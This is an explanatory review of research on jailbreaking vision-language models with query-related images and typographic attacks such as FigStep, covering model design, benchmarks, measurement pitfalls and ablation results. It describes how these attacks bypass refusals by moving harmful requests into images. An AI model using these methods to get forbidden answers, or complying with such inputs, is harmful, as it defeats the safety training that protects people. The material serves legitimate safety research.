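# Query-related image attacks on vision-language models and how they differ from typographic attacks

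## How vision-language models take in images and learn to refuse

A query-related image attack tries to get a vision-language model (VLM) to answer a harmful question by showing it a picture of what the question is about. A VLM takes images and text as input and writes text; many papers call it a "multimodal large language model" or "large vision-language model". Most VLMs are meant to refuse a typed question like "How do I make [restricted item]?", but some answer when the question comes with a picture of the item. A typographic attack tries to get past the same refusal by placing legible words in the image. Researchers have studied both attacks since 2023, often on the same benchmarks, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an image enters the model and where the refusal comes from.

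### From picture to answer

When a user uploads a photograph of the item and types the question, most VLMs process them with an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model. It is a convenient example because much of the early evidence on image attacks comes from it.

LLaVA-1.5 uses the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. The encoder divides an image into a 24-by-24 grid and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP's training made each image's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. Images and text therefore share one vector space, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*.

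CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model's input, so the connector translates them. The original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for the job:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the trainable matrix, and H holds new vectors that are the same size as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a small two-layer network.

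The language model, Vicuna, then receives the image and text as one sequence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes this sequence as the 576 visual vectors followed by the vectors for the typed text. A question of a dozen tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) is a small part of it. Vicuna generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it, including both the image and the text.

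Newer open models keep this design. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like those of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor with the same three parts, in which the connector compresses each block of four neighbouring features into one visual token, and extra connectors feed features from the middle of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Word vectors still come from a fixed vocabulary, while visual vectors can take any value.

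Text-to-image generators do the reverse of vision-language models, taking a written description and returning a picture. Stable Diffusion appears most often in this literature. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists it with Midjourney and DALL-E among the tools researchers use to build their own test sets. Researchers don't need to find a photograph of [restricted item] if a generator can produce an image from its name.

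### Which parts learn at which stage

LLaVA's developers joined an existing encoder and language model in two stages. They first froze both and trained only the connector, on 595,000 images with captions, so that it turned the encoder's output into vectors the language model could use. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, with the encoder still frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same two stages, with 558,000 samples in the first and 665,000 in the second. Training its 13-billion-parameter version takes about a day on eight A100 graphics processors and uses only public data, so a university group can retrain it or study its components.

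Neither stage has a step for teaching refusals. What LLaVA-1.5 refuses, it refuses mostly because of what Vicuna had learned from text.

Training methods vary. Training for MiniGPT-4, another open model common in attack papers, updates only the connector. Qwen3-VL's training starts with the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, continues with all three parts on roughly two trillion more, and finishes with supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence as the usual recipe and notes growing interest in instead introducing images early in the language model's pretraining.

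### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. After pretraining, developers teach a language model to refuse by showing it examples of the replies they want and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. A model can also reply safely without refusing. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models with safe-completions, an approach meant to keep disallowed content out of the answer.

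A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where it meant getting round Apple's restrictions on the iPhone. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, the paper behind the best-known typographic attack, give a formal version. Let Q be the forbidden request, Q′ the altered one, M the model, and O a function that returns 1 when a response serves the purpose of the original request. Then Q′ is a jailbreak if

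Pr[O(Q, M(Q′)) = 1] > Pr[O(Q, M(Q)) = 1]

A response counts only if it serves the purpose of the *original* request, so a fluent answer to some harmless question does not qualify. The definition is also relative to what the model refuses without the attack. The version of MiniGPT-4 built on an early Vicuna gave prohibited answers to 83.4% of the harmful questions that Gong and colleagues typed in as text. Their attack, which prints the whole request in the image (instruction typography), raised that only to 85.2%, because the model rarely refused even without it.

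### Why safety training on text may not reach images

One explanation is that visual training weakens the language model's existing tendency to refuse. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by giving the same text-only requests to Vicuna and to LLaVA-1.5, which is built on it. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in the XSTest benchmark, while the LLaVA model built on it answered 26.5%. On plain harmful instructions from AdvBench, the share rose only from 3.3% to 6.5%. They had also found harmful samples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered the XSTest figure only to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's.

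Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a much larger loss in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* After they trained Llama 2 Chat on filtered data using LLaVA's method, the average success rate of harmful text prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of that rise came from WildJailbreak, one of their two text benchmarks; on the other, SorryBench, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. However, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite studies in which the fine-tuned language model lost very little of its safety. The loss therefore seems to be real but to depend a good deal on the base model and the test prompts.

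Forgetting cannot be the full explanation, because the language model in MiniGPT-4 does not change during visual training. Gong and colleagues tested the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 on 50 harmful questions, presenting the same information in two forms. The attack succeeded on 30% of the questions when they were typed as text, and on 90% when the request was printed in an image and accompanied by a harmless text prompt. The model could still refuse, but the image bypassed its refusals. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that connector training matches visual vectors to the meaning of text but not to the safety behaviour that developers had trained for text. Other groups have looked for signs of this in the model's internal activations.

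If that is right, more safety training on text should help little against images. Lee and colleagues used text-only safety data to preference-train a VLM built on Tulu 2, a language model without prior reinforcement learning from human feedback. The average attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text benchmarks, but only from 94.8% to 87.6% on FigStep's instruction typography and from 96.0% to 91.7% on MM-SafetyBench, which mixes generated pictures with printed keywords. Training on safety data that included images lowered the rates to 21.0% on FigStep and 11.0% on MM-SafetyBench.

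The two datasets differ in more than their images, and *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that "unlearning" harmful text in the language model alone, with the encoder and connector frozen, protected VLMs surprisingly well against attacks through images. The range of harms in the data mattered much more than whether the data included pictures. At least some forms of text training can therefore protect against image attacks, but the evidence shows that a language model's existing safety training can't be assumed to carry over to images by itself.

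### How researchers count a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule or another model, and the choice affects the measured rate.

Gong and colleagues read 66,000 responses themselves because they did not trust the automated judges of the time. For their main results, Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. They checked this keyword rule with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content. Lee and colleagues relied on a later version of Llama Guard.

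Keyword rules have a particular weakness with VLMs because they can count a confused reply about the image as a successful jailbreak. CogVLM, one of the models that Gong and colleagues tested, often responded to typed harmful questions by saying that the image mentioned no such method. A human judge marks the attack as a failure because the reply contains no harmful answer, but a rule that looks only for refusal phrases can count it as a success because the reply contains no refusal.

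Judge error also distorts comparisons between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. The same thing can happen with two attacks on one system, if one of them produces more of the odd responses that fool the judge.

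Then there is the number of tries. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. Many papers send each request several times and count it as answered if any attempt works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 20%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. Gong and colleagues used this best-of-five rule, and they also report success rates for instruction typography with other numbers of attempts. With one attempt per question, the rate was 82% on LLaVA-1.5 and up to about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. Three attempts raised the rate above 80% on all three models, and ten raised it to 98% on MiniGPT-4. Five attempts gave 90% on MiniGPT-4, less than the 99% the formula predicts when p is 60% for every question, because some questions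 are harder to get answered than others.

Retrying alone can produce successes that a paper credits to its attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. The strongest of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, also on a best-of-many count, though with a different judge. A best-of-five attack success rate is therefore not directly comparable to a single-attempt rate.

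### Who the attacker is

In the attacks compared here, the attacker is the user, who wants a forbidden answer. Nobody has tampered with the model or planted an image for an innocent person to upload. Gong and colleagues describe a user who can send text and an image in a single turn, read the reply, and at most adjust a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The user cannot see the model's weights or internal states. Security researchers call this black-box access, and anyone with an account has it.

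Gradient-based attacks are a third kind of image attack, and they usually require access to the model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output, then make many small changes to the pixels that push the model towards a harmful answer. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a single image made this way could get a safety-trained VLM to comply with a wide range of harmful instructions. *Retention Score* (2024) describes a variant for models whose weights the attacker cannot see, in which the attacker runs the calculation on CLIP and then uses the resulting image on the target model. Gradient-based images need not show or spell out anything related to the request, whereas query-related images and typographic attacks work through content that a person can see or read. An attacker can make these with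 an image generator or a text editor.

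## Attacks that pair a harmful query with a picture of its subject

In a query-related image attack, the picture shows the subject of the harmful query without spelling it out. For "How do I make [restricted item]?", the picture might be a photograph of the item from a web search or a generated image of it.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack in November 2023, the same month Gong and colleagues released FigStep. The paper's first title was *Query-Relevant Images Jailbreak Large Multi-Modal Models*, which its project page still uses in the citation. Liu and colleagues later renamed the paper after their benchmark, but many researchers still call the attack "query-relevant" or "QR". Liu and colleagues also applied the term "query-relevant" to keyword typography, in which the image only prints the question's key phrase.

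### The first experiment

Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 300 harmful questions on three topics, each question twice with a different image. One image was a relevant result from a Google search, and the other was an irrelevant image picked at random from LLaVA-150K, a dataset used to train LLaVA. The question stayed in the text both times.

With irrelevant images, the ASR was about 5.1% for questions about illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. In the other cases, LLaVA-1.5 refused or warned the user. Relevant images raised the rate sharply on all three topics. The paper gives no exact figures for these higher rates, only bars on a chart whose axis ends at 40%.

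The rates for irrelevant images are close to those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the full benchmark with no image, which were 5.3% for illegal activity and 3.8% for hate speech. (The 13-billion-parameter version scored 21.3% and 4.9%.) An unrelated photograph therefore seems to have had little effect by itself.

Whether relatedness explains the rise is less certain. A web search for the subject of a harmful question tends to return pictures that look harmful themselves, unlike a random draw from a general dataset. LLaVA-1.5 had also seen the random images during training. The experiment shows that something about the relevant images mattered, but it can't separate the effect of their relation to the question from the effect of their harmful content.

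### How MM-SafetyBench pairs questions with images

The benchmark grew out of this experiment, and Liu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote questions for 13 scenarios that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. The researchers removed repeats and any question that GPT-4 itself answered precisely.
2. GPT-4 picked out the key phrase of each question. In "How do I make [restricted item]?", that is the name of the item.
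3. The researchers turned each key phrase into three images: a Stable Diffusion picture, the phrase in black letters on white (keyword typography), and the picture with the phrase printed beneath it (a combined image).
4. They reworded the question so that it refers to the image and no longer contains the key phrase.

This gave 1,680 questions and 5,040 text-image pairs. Only a third of the pairs use a picture without printed words, so an overall MM-SafetyBench score mostly reflects images that contain typography. Papers that use the benchmark for comparison often run only the combined images and report the result as "query-relevant". On LLaVA-1.5, the picture alone was the weakest of the three image types.

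The definition of a successful attack also varies across the benchmark. In eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, a response counts as unsafe if it contains harmful content. In the two political scenarios, it counts as unsafe if the model expresses a political opinion. For legal, financial and health questions, a safe response has to include a risk warning and a statement that the model is not certified to advise. These five political and professional scenarios hold 708 of the 1,680 questions. Without any image, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 gave "unsafe" answers to between 79% and 95% of the questions in each of the five. An average over all 13 scenarios is therefore high before any image is added, and much of it has little to do with jailbreaking in the usual sense.

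The pictures vary in quality because Stable Diffusion received little more than the key phrase. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Contextual Attack*, found that some did not match their questions, and regenerated part of the set using fuller descriptions and a newer version of Stable Diffusion. A physical object is easy to depict, but a key phrase that names an abstract idea may have no obvious picture.

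### Whether the text still names the subject

The first experiment and the benchmark use the image in different ways. In the explicit text condition, the user types "How do I make [restricted item]?" and attaches a picture of the item. The text contains the whole request, so a model could refuse it without using the image. In the implicit text condition, the user types "How do I make the item in this picture?" The text is harmless on its own because only the image identifies the item.

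The first experiment used the explicit text condition, while the benchmark uses the implicit one, in which reworded questions leave out the malicious term. Liu and colleagues obscure this difference in the abstract of the version published in 2024, where they describe the attack as relevant images "paired with a malicious text query".

Only the explicit text condition can isolate the effect of relatedness. If t is the original question, the effect is

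ASR(t, related image) − ASR(t, unrelated image)

The text is the same on both sides, so the difference must come from the images. In the implicit text condition, the text changes to a reworded version t′, and researchers usually compare

ASR(t′, related image) with ASR(t, no image)

This attack both adds an image and removes the harmful term from the text. A higher success rate could mean that the picture weakened the model's refusals, or only that the text no longer contained a word the model had learned to refuse. Swapping in an unrelated image does not separate these explanations because it changes the request. With a photograph of a chair, "How do I make the item in this picture?" becomes a question about making a chair. A better control would hide the same term somewhere in the text and use no image.

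In the implicit text condition, the attack can also fail because the model doesn't recognise the subject. Liu and colleagues found that some models looked safe only because they misread the image or gave off-topic answers. IDEFICS, an open VLM, had a low attack success rate because it produced irrelevant text. The researchers therefore counted refusals separately, and no model they tested combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

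### More tests with the request left in the text

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, ran a larger test in the explicit text condition. They used GPT-4 to generate 50 harmful keywords for each of five topics (violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse) and to help write three instructions for each keyword, 750 in all. For each keyword, they retrieved five images from Google and used CLIP to choose the closest match. They sent each instruction to the models with no image, with a blank image and with the matching photograph. To identify harmful responses, they used Beaver-Dam-7B, a model trained on human judgements of harmful content.

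| Model | Text only | Blank image | Related photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

The related photograph produced the highest rate on every model. But the blank image alone produced two thirds of the total increase on LLaVA-1.5 and about three quarters on Gemini Pro Vision, so a large part of the effect on these models came from the presence of any image. The cause of the remaining increase is unclear, as in the first experiment, because the photographs were both related and harmful, and Li and colleagues did not test an ordinary unrelated photograph.

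These results are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 refused nearly all the questions paired with irrelevant photographs. The two groups used different questions and judges. A random photograph may also affect a model differently from a blank square.

A third dataset, *JailBreakV*, allows a comparison of all these kinds of image, although Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether jailbreaks written for text-only language models also work on VLMs. They first assembled RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful queries under 16 safety policies. Some of the queries came from existing datasets, and the researchers or GPT models wrote the rest. They then generated about 90,000 text jailbreaks from these queries and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most language models.

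Luo and colleagues' benchmark, JailBreakV-28K, pairs each of the 5,000 prompts separately with a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a Stable Diffusion picture of the prompt's keywords. These 20,000 pairs make up most of the benchmark. The other 8,000 come from applying FigStep and the three MM-SafetyBench image types to the RedTeam-2K queries.

Most of the text jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact inside a longer prompt, so the 20,000 pairs are close to the explicit text condition. The pairs succeeded 50.5% of the time on average across ten open VLMs, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the type of image made little difference. The related picture succeeded more often than the unrelated photograph on all ten models, by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, but more often than the blank image on only five. When the text is already a strong jailbreak, a related picture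 adds little, and some of its advantage over an unrelated photograph may come from the photograph distracting the model.

### Moving the subject into the image

Most later attacks use the implicit text condition and add something to the picture. After their first test, Li and colleagues built HADES, which replaces the keyword in the text with a pointer to the image and prints the keyword there. They print the keyword because models often fail to recognise abstract ideas and behaviours in photographs. They place a generated picture of a related scene above the printed word, and a language model revises the scene's description over several rounds to make it more harmful. They also attach a gradient-based image when the model's weights are available.

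Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time, starting from an image of the printed keyword with the original text unchanged:

| Model | Printed keyword, original text | Keyword removed from text | Generated picture added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.4% | 51.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4V | 1.7% | 3.2% | 15.1% |

Removing the keyword from the text raised the attack's success rate on Gemini Pro Vision but lowered it on LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 often misread the printed word, and that its weak safety training left little to gain from hiding the word. The generated picture raised the success rate on all three models by 12 to 20 points, perhaps partly by helping them infer the missing word.

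The best-known HADES result, a 90.3% success rate on LLaVA-1.5, includes the gradient-based image, so it does not measure the effect of query-related pictures alone. Even the last column of the table describes a combined image, because the keyword is still printed below the picture. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) used the same dataset and found higher success rates when the image and the text prompt were more similar in meaning.

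A picture can help an attack without showing the subject of the question. *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a portrait of a character who would plausibly give the forbidden answer, such as a criminal. A language model generates the character, and Stable Diffusion generates the portrait. The final image has a typed description of the character at the top, the portrait in the middle and the full harmful request, also typed, at the bottom. The text prompt asks the model to play the person in the image. The attack is therefore mainly instruction typography with a picture added.

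To find out what the portrait contributes, Ma and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the image while keeping the printed request. On LLaVA-1.6, the request succeeded 32.8% of the time with the portrait alone, 27.5% with the typed description alone and 38.0% with both. When they kept the description but replaced the portrait with one of "a benign person", the rate fell to 18.3%, below the rate with no portrait. The same replacement lowered the rate on the other three models tested. The content of the picture therefore affected the response even when the request was printed.

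Ma and colleagues also looked for a single character that would work for every query. They generated several candidates, tested them on one part of RedTeam-2K and then tried the best one on new queries. It succeeded on 45.0% of these on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 38.0% for characters designed for each query. This is not a fair comparison of general and specific pictures, because the single character was selected for its performance. The results do show that a picture can support an attack without matching the particular query.

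Miao and colleagues argue that in earlier attacks the image mostly triggers a harmful answer without adding information the answer needs. Their Visual Contextual Attack makes the request depend on details of a realistic scene and puts an invented conversation about that scene before it. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of MM-SafetyBench questions with up to five attempts per question, while the benchmark's own combined images succeeded on 22.2%.

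Much of that gain may come from the text. In a test on 50 questions with one attack sequence for each, removing only the invented conversation reduced the success rate from 50% to 36%, and removing only a step that rewrites the final request reduced it to 42%. An attacker who can fabricate the model's replies also has more power than one who only attaches an image to a question.

### Scenes that imply an object they do not show

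*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) removes the harmful subject from both the text and the visible image. The attack starts with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and replaces up to four harmful terms in each with placeholders. "How do I make [restricted item]?" would become "How do I make X1?" A generator then makes a realistic scene containing the item, and an editing step replaces the item with a harmless object, such as a banana, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The target model has to infer from the surroundings what the banana stands for. The image is query-related only in a loose sense, since it conveys its subject entirely through context.

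Azulay and colleagues also ran a text control, which earlier work in the implicit text condition lacked. They wrote sentences about the harmful subject, replaced the harmful word with "banana" and asked the model to work out the original meaning before answering the same neutral request. Like the image attack, this version hides the harmful word, but it uses no images. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

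| Model | Object replaced in a scene | Word replaced in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.1% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1% | 8.1% |

Hiding the harmful term with an image worked better than hiding it with a sentence on three models and worse on the other three. Images had a large advantage only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most of these models, hiding the term seems to have mattered more than whether an image or a sentence hid it. A high success rate in the implicit text condition is therefore weak evidence that a model is especially vulnerable to images, unless the researchers also tested hiding the term with text.

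Three language models judged each response, which counted as a success only if at least two rated it a clear and usable answer to the original request. With one attempt instead of five, the success rates for scenes fell to 34.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Azulay and colleagues tested three other ways to convey a hidden term. The first replaces a word on a book cover or sign and relies on the rest of the design to suggest the original, the second encodes the request in symbols with a written key, and the third uses picture riddles. The symbol code gave the clearest evidence of a weakness specific to images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 40.9% of requests as images and 10.7% as text. The riddles worked better as text on all five models with reported results for both versions.

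The attacks in these tests often failed because the models misunderstood the request. In early trials, models frequently described the images literally or went off topic until the researchers told them to decode the hidden term first. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks could therefore become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning.

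## Attacks that put written words into the image

An attacker can also write the subject into the image, so that the model reads it instead of recognising it from a picture. Researchers use "typographic" for three different attacks of this kind. A misleading label makes a model misidentify what a picture shows. A typographic jailbreak moves a forbidden request from the text into the image. An injected command is an instruction that somebody other than the user has placed in the model's input. Only the jailbreak is meant to elicit a forbidden answer, so success rates for misleading labels and injected commands are weak evidence about whether a model will refuse a forbidden request.

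### Misleading labels

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the original attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, an OpenAI study of CLIP. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of several captions, one for each possible label, and choosing the closest. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attack.

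CLIP was trained only to match images to captions, but being able to read text in the images helps with that. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a finding that half the images in LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, contain text. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to an idea whether it appears as a picture or as writing. OpenAI describes one that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

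Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how widespread the weakness is. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". They also made two other versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered and one with the same word typed in digitally. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwriting than with the writing covered, and 36 points lower with the typed word.

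Random guessing would score 50% on this test. OpenAI's version of the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 scored 99.2% with the writing covered and 33.9% with it visible, so it chose the written word about two times in three. Another encoder design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on its training data. It scored 88.7% after training on one web collection, but 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP had first selected the images that best matched their captions. This selection seems to have passed CLIP's own weakness to written words on to the new encoder.

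VLMs inherit some of this from their encoders, but the size of the loss varies a great deal:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models share one encoder, so the largest model's advantage probably comes from its language model. But the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the largest LLaVA, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on the test did not clearly improve it, although Westerhoff and colleagues describe that experiment as preliminary.

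A language model can help a VLM resist these attacks because the image encoder often preserves both the object and the written word. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) showed this by changing the captions that CLIP could choose from. When the only options were "dog" and "cat", CLIP followed the word written on the picture. When the options included a cat with the word "dog" written on it, CLIP could usually tell the object from the word, so the limited choice of captions was part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues then gave VLMs more informative prompts, including requests to describe the image in more detail, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 42.1 to 13.9 percentage points.

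Wang and colleagues wrote each of 579 words on 30,940 pictures that an open version of CLIP had classified correctly, and found that some words caused far more errors than others. An attack worked best when CLIP's vector for the word was already close to its vector for the picture. Their explanation is that a small shift is enough to move a picture into a neighbouring category.

### How a written word takes over in CLIP

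In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect through CLIP's layers. They printed wrong labels on photographs and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover either the object or the printed word from each layer's activations. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, a probe could recover the word more than 99% of the time.

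Attention heads move information between positions in the network. The rise came after a few heads that focused heavily on the part of the image containing text. These heads carried the word from the image patches into CLIP's summary vector, which CLIP compares with captions.

Hufe and colleagues then switched off heads one by one, starting with those most focused on text. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the mislabelled pictures, and they stopped before ordinary accuracy fell by a full percentage point. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 22 points. They also gradually varied how strongly the selected heads attended to the image patches, and the printed word affected the classification more as this attention increased. This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors and don't merely respond to text.

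The finding applies less directly to jailbreaks because Dyslexify changes CLIP's summary vector but not how CLIP processes the patches. LLaVA passes the 576 patch vectors to its language model, so the printed words should still reach it.

### A wrong label that a robot acts on

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested whether misleading labels could fool a simulated household robot that fetches a named object and delivers it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the object itself. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker in 37 of those trials and an object standing in front of the sticker in the other three.

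The robot stores recognised objects in a 3D map and does not check them again, so a single misreading was enough to misdirect the rest of the task. In several trials, it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back to pick it up.

The original robot was not vulnerable, because its object detector does not match images to text as CLIP does. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it, after confirming that a CLIP-based navigation agent made the same kind of mistake. They also chose positions where the robot was likely to see the sticker. The 59 trials were the only ones, out of 1,199, in which the robot without a sticker completed the task or failed only when putting the object down. The 67.8% figure is for a robot they had deliberately made vulnerable and is not an estimate for household robots in general.

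### FigStep: printing the forbidden request

FigStep gets past a model's refusals by exploiting its ability to read text in images. Gong and colleagues reword the question "How do I make [restricted item]?" as the heading of a list, "Steps to make [restricted item]". They print the heading in black on white above three empty numbered lines. The text prompt asks the model to fill in the list. This prompt is the same for every request and doesn't name the item, so only the image shows what the user wants.

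They tested the attack on 500 questions that GPT-4 had written, 50 on each of ten topics restricted by OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies. The table gives the share of questions answered, with human judges and up to five attempts per question:

| Model | Plain text question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 Chat 7B) | 23.8% | 82.6% |
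| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The averages make the attack look somewhat more effective at bypassing refusals than it was. CogVLM has by far the largest increase, but its low rate for plain questions is mostly due to confused replies rather than refusals. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for plain questions and 81.6% for FigStep, a difference of about 30 points instead of 38. FigStep had its lowest success rate on MiniGPT-4 with the smaller Vicuna, which misunderstood the attack and often gave meaningless or invented answers.

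The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 provides clearer evidence that FigStep gets past refusals. On the three of the ten topics that concern professional advice, this model already answered 67.3% of typed questions. On the other seven, it answered only 5.1% of typed questions but 76.9% with FigStep.

Gong and colleagues then tested 150 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware that this model had never answered when they were typed plainly. FigStep succeeded on 82% of the questions about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware. The corresponding rates were 52%, 22% and 54% for the best of five jailbreaks designed for text-only models, and 28%, 18% and 30% for an earlier attack that used keyword typography. FigStep also outperformed the query-related images in the same test.

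The commercial models were more resistant. On 50 questions, the attack raised the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had described a tool for GPT-4V that reads text in images. GPT-4o lost only three points to misleading labels in the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, so a model can identify objects correctly despite misleading writing and still carry out a request written in an image that it would refuse as text.

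### Why FigStep needs both the image and the text

To find out which parts of the attack matter, Gong and colleagues moved its words between the image and the text. They used 50 questions, five from each topic, so each question accounts for two percentage points.

| Text prompt | Image | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | None | 32% | 18% | 10% |
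| Unfinished list | None | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Unfinished list and instruction to complete it | None | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| None | Unfinished list | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Request to answer the question in the image | Plain question | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Instruction to complete the list (FigStep) | Unfinished list | 92% | 90% | 82% |

On LLaVA-1.5, plain text questions succeeded 32% of the time. Rewording them as an unfinished list and adding an instruction to complete it raised the rate by 28 points to 60%, without any image. Moving the list into the image while keeping the instruction in the text raised it another 32 points to 92%. On MiniGPT-4, the same two changes added 12 and 60 points.

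On LLaVA-1.5, the image of the unfinished list succeeded on only 4% of questions without a text instruction. Gong and colleagues explain that the model could not tell what the user wanted. FigStep puts the harmful subject in the image, which keeps it out of the text, where the model's safety training works best. The task is set by a harmless instruction in the text, where the model is most likely to follow it.

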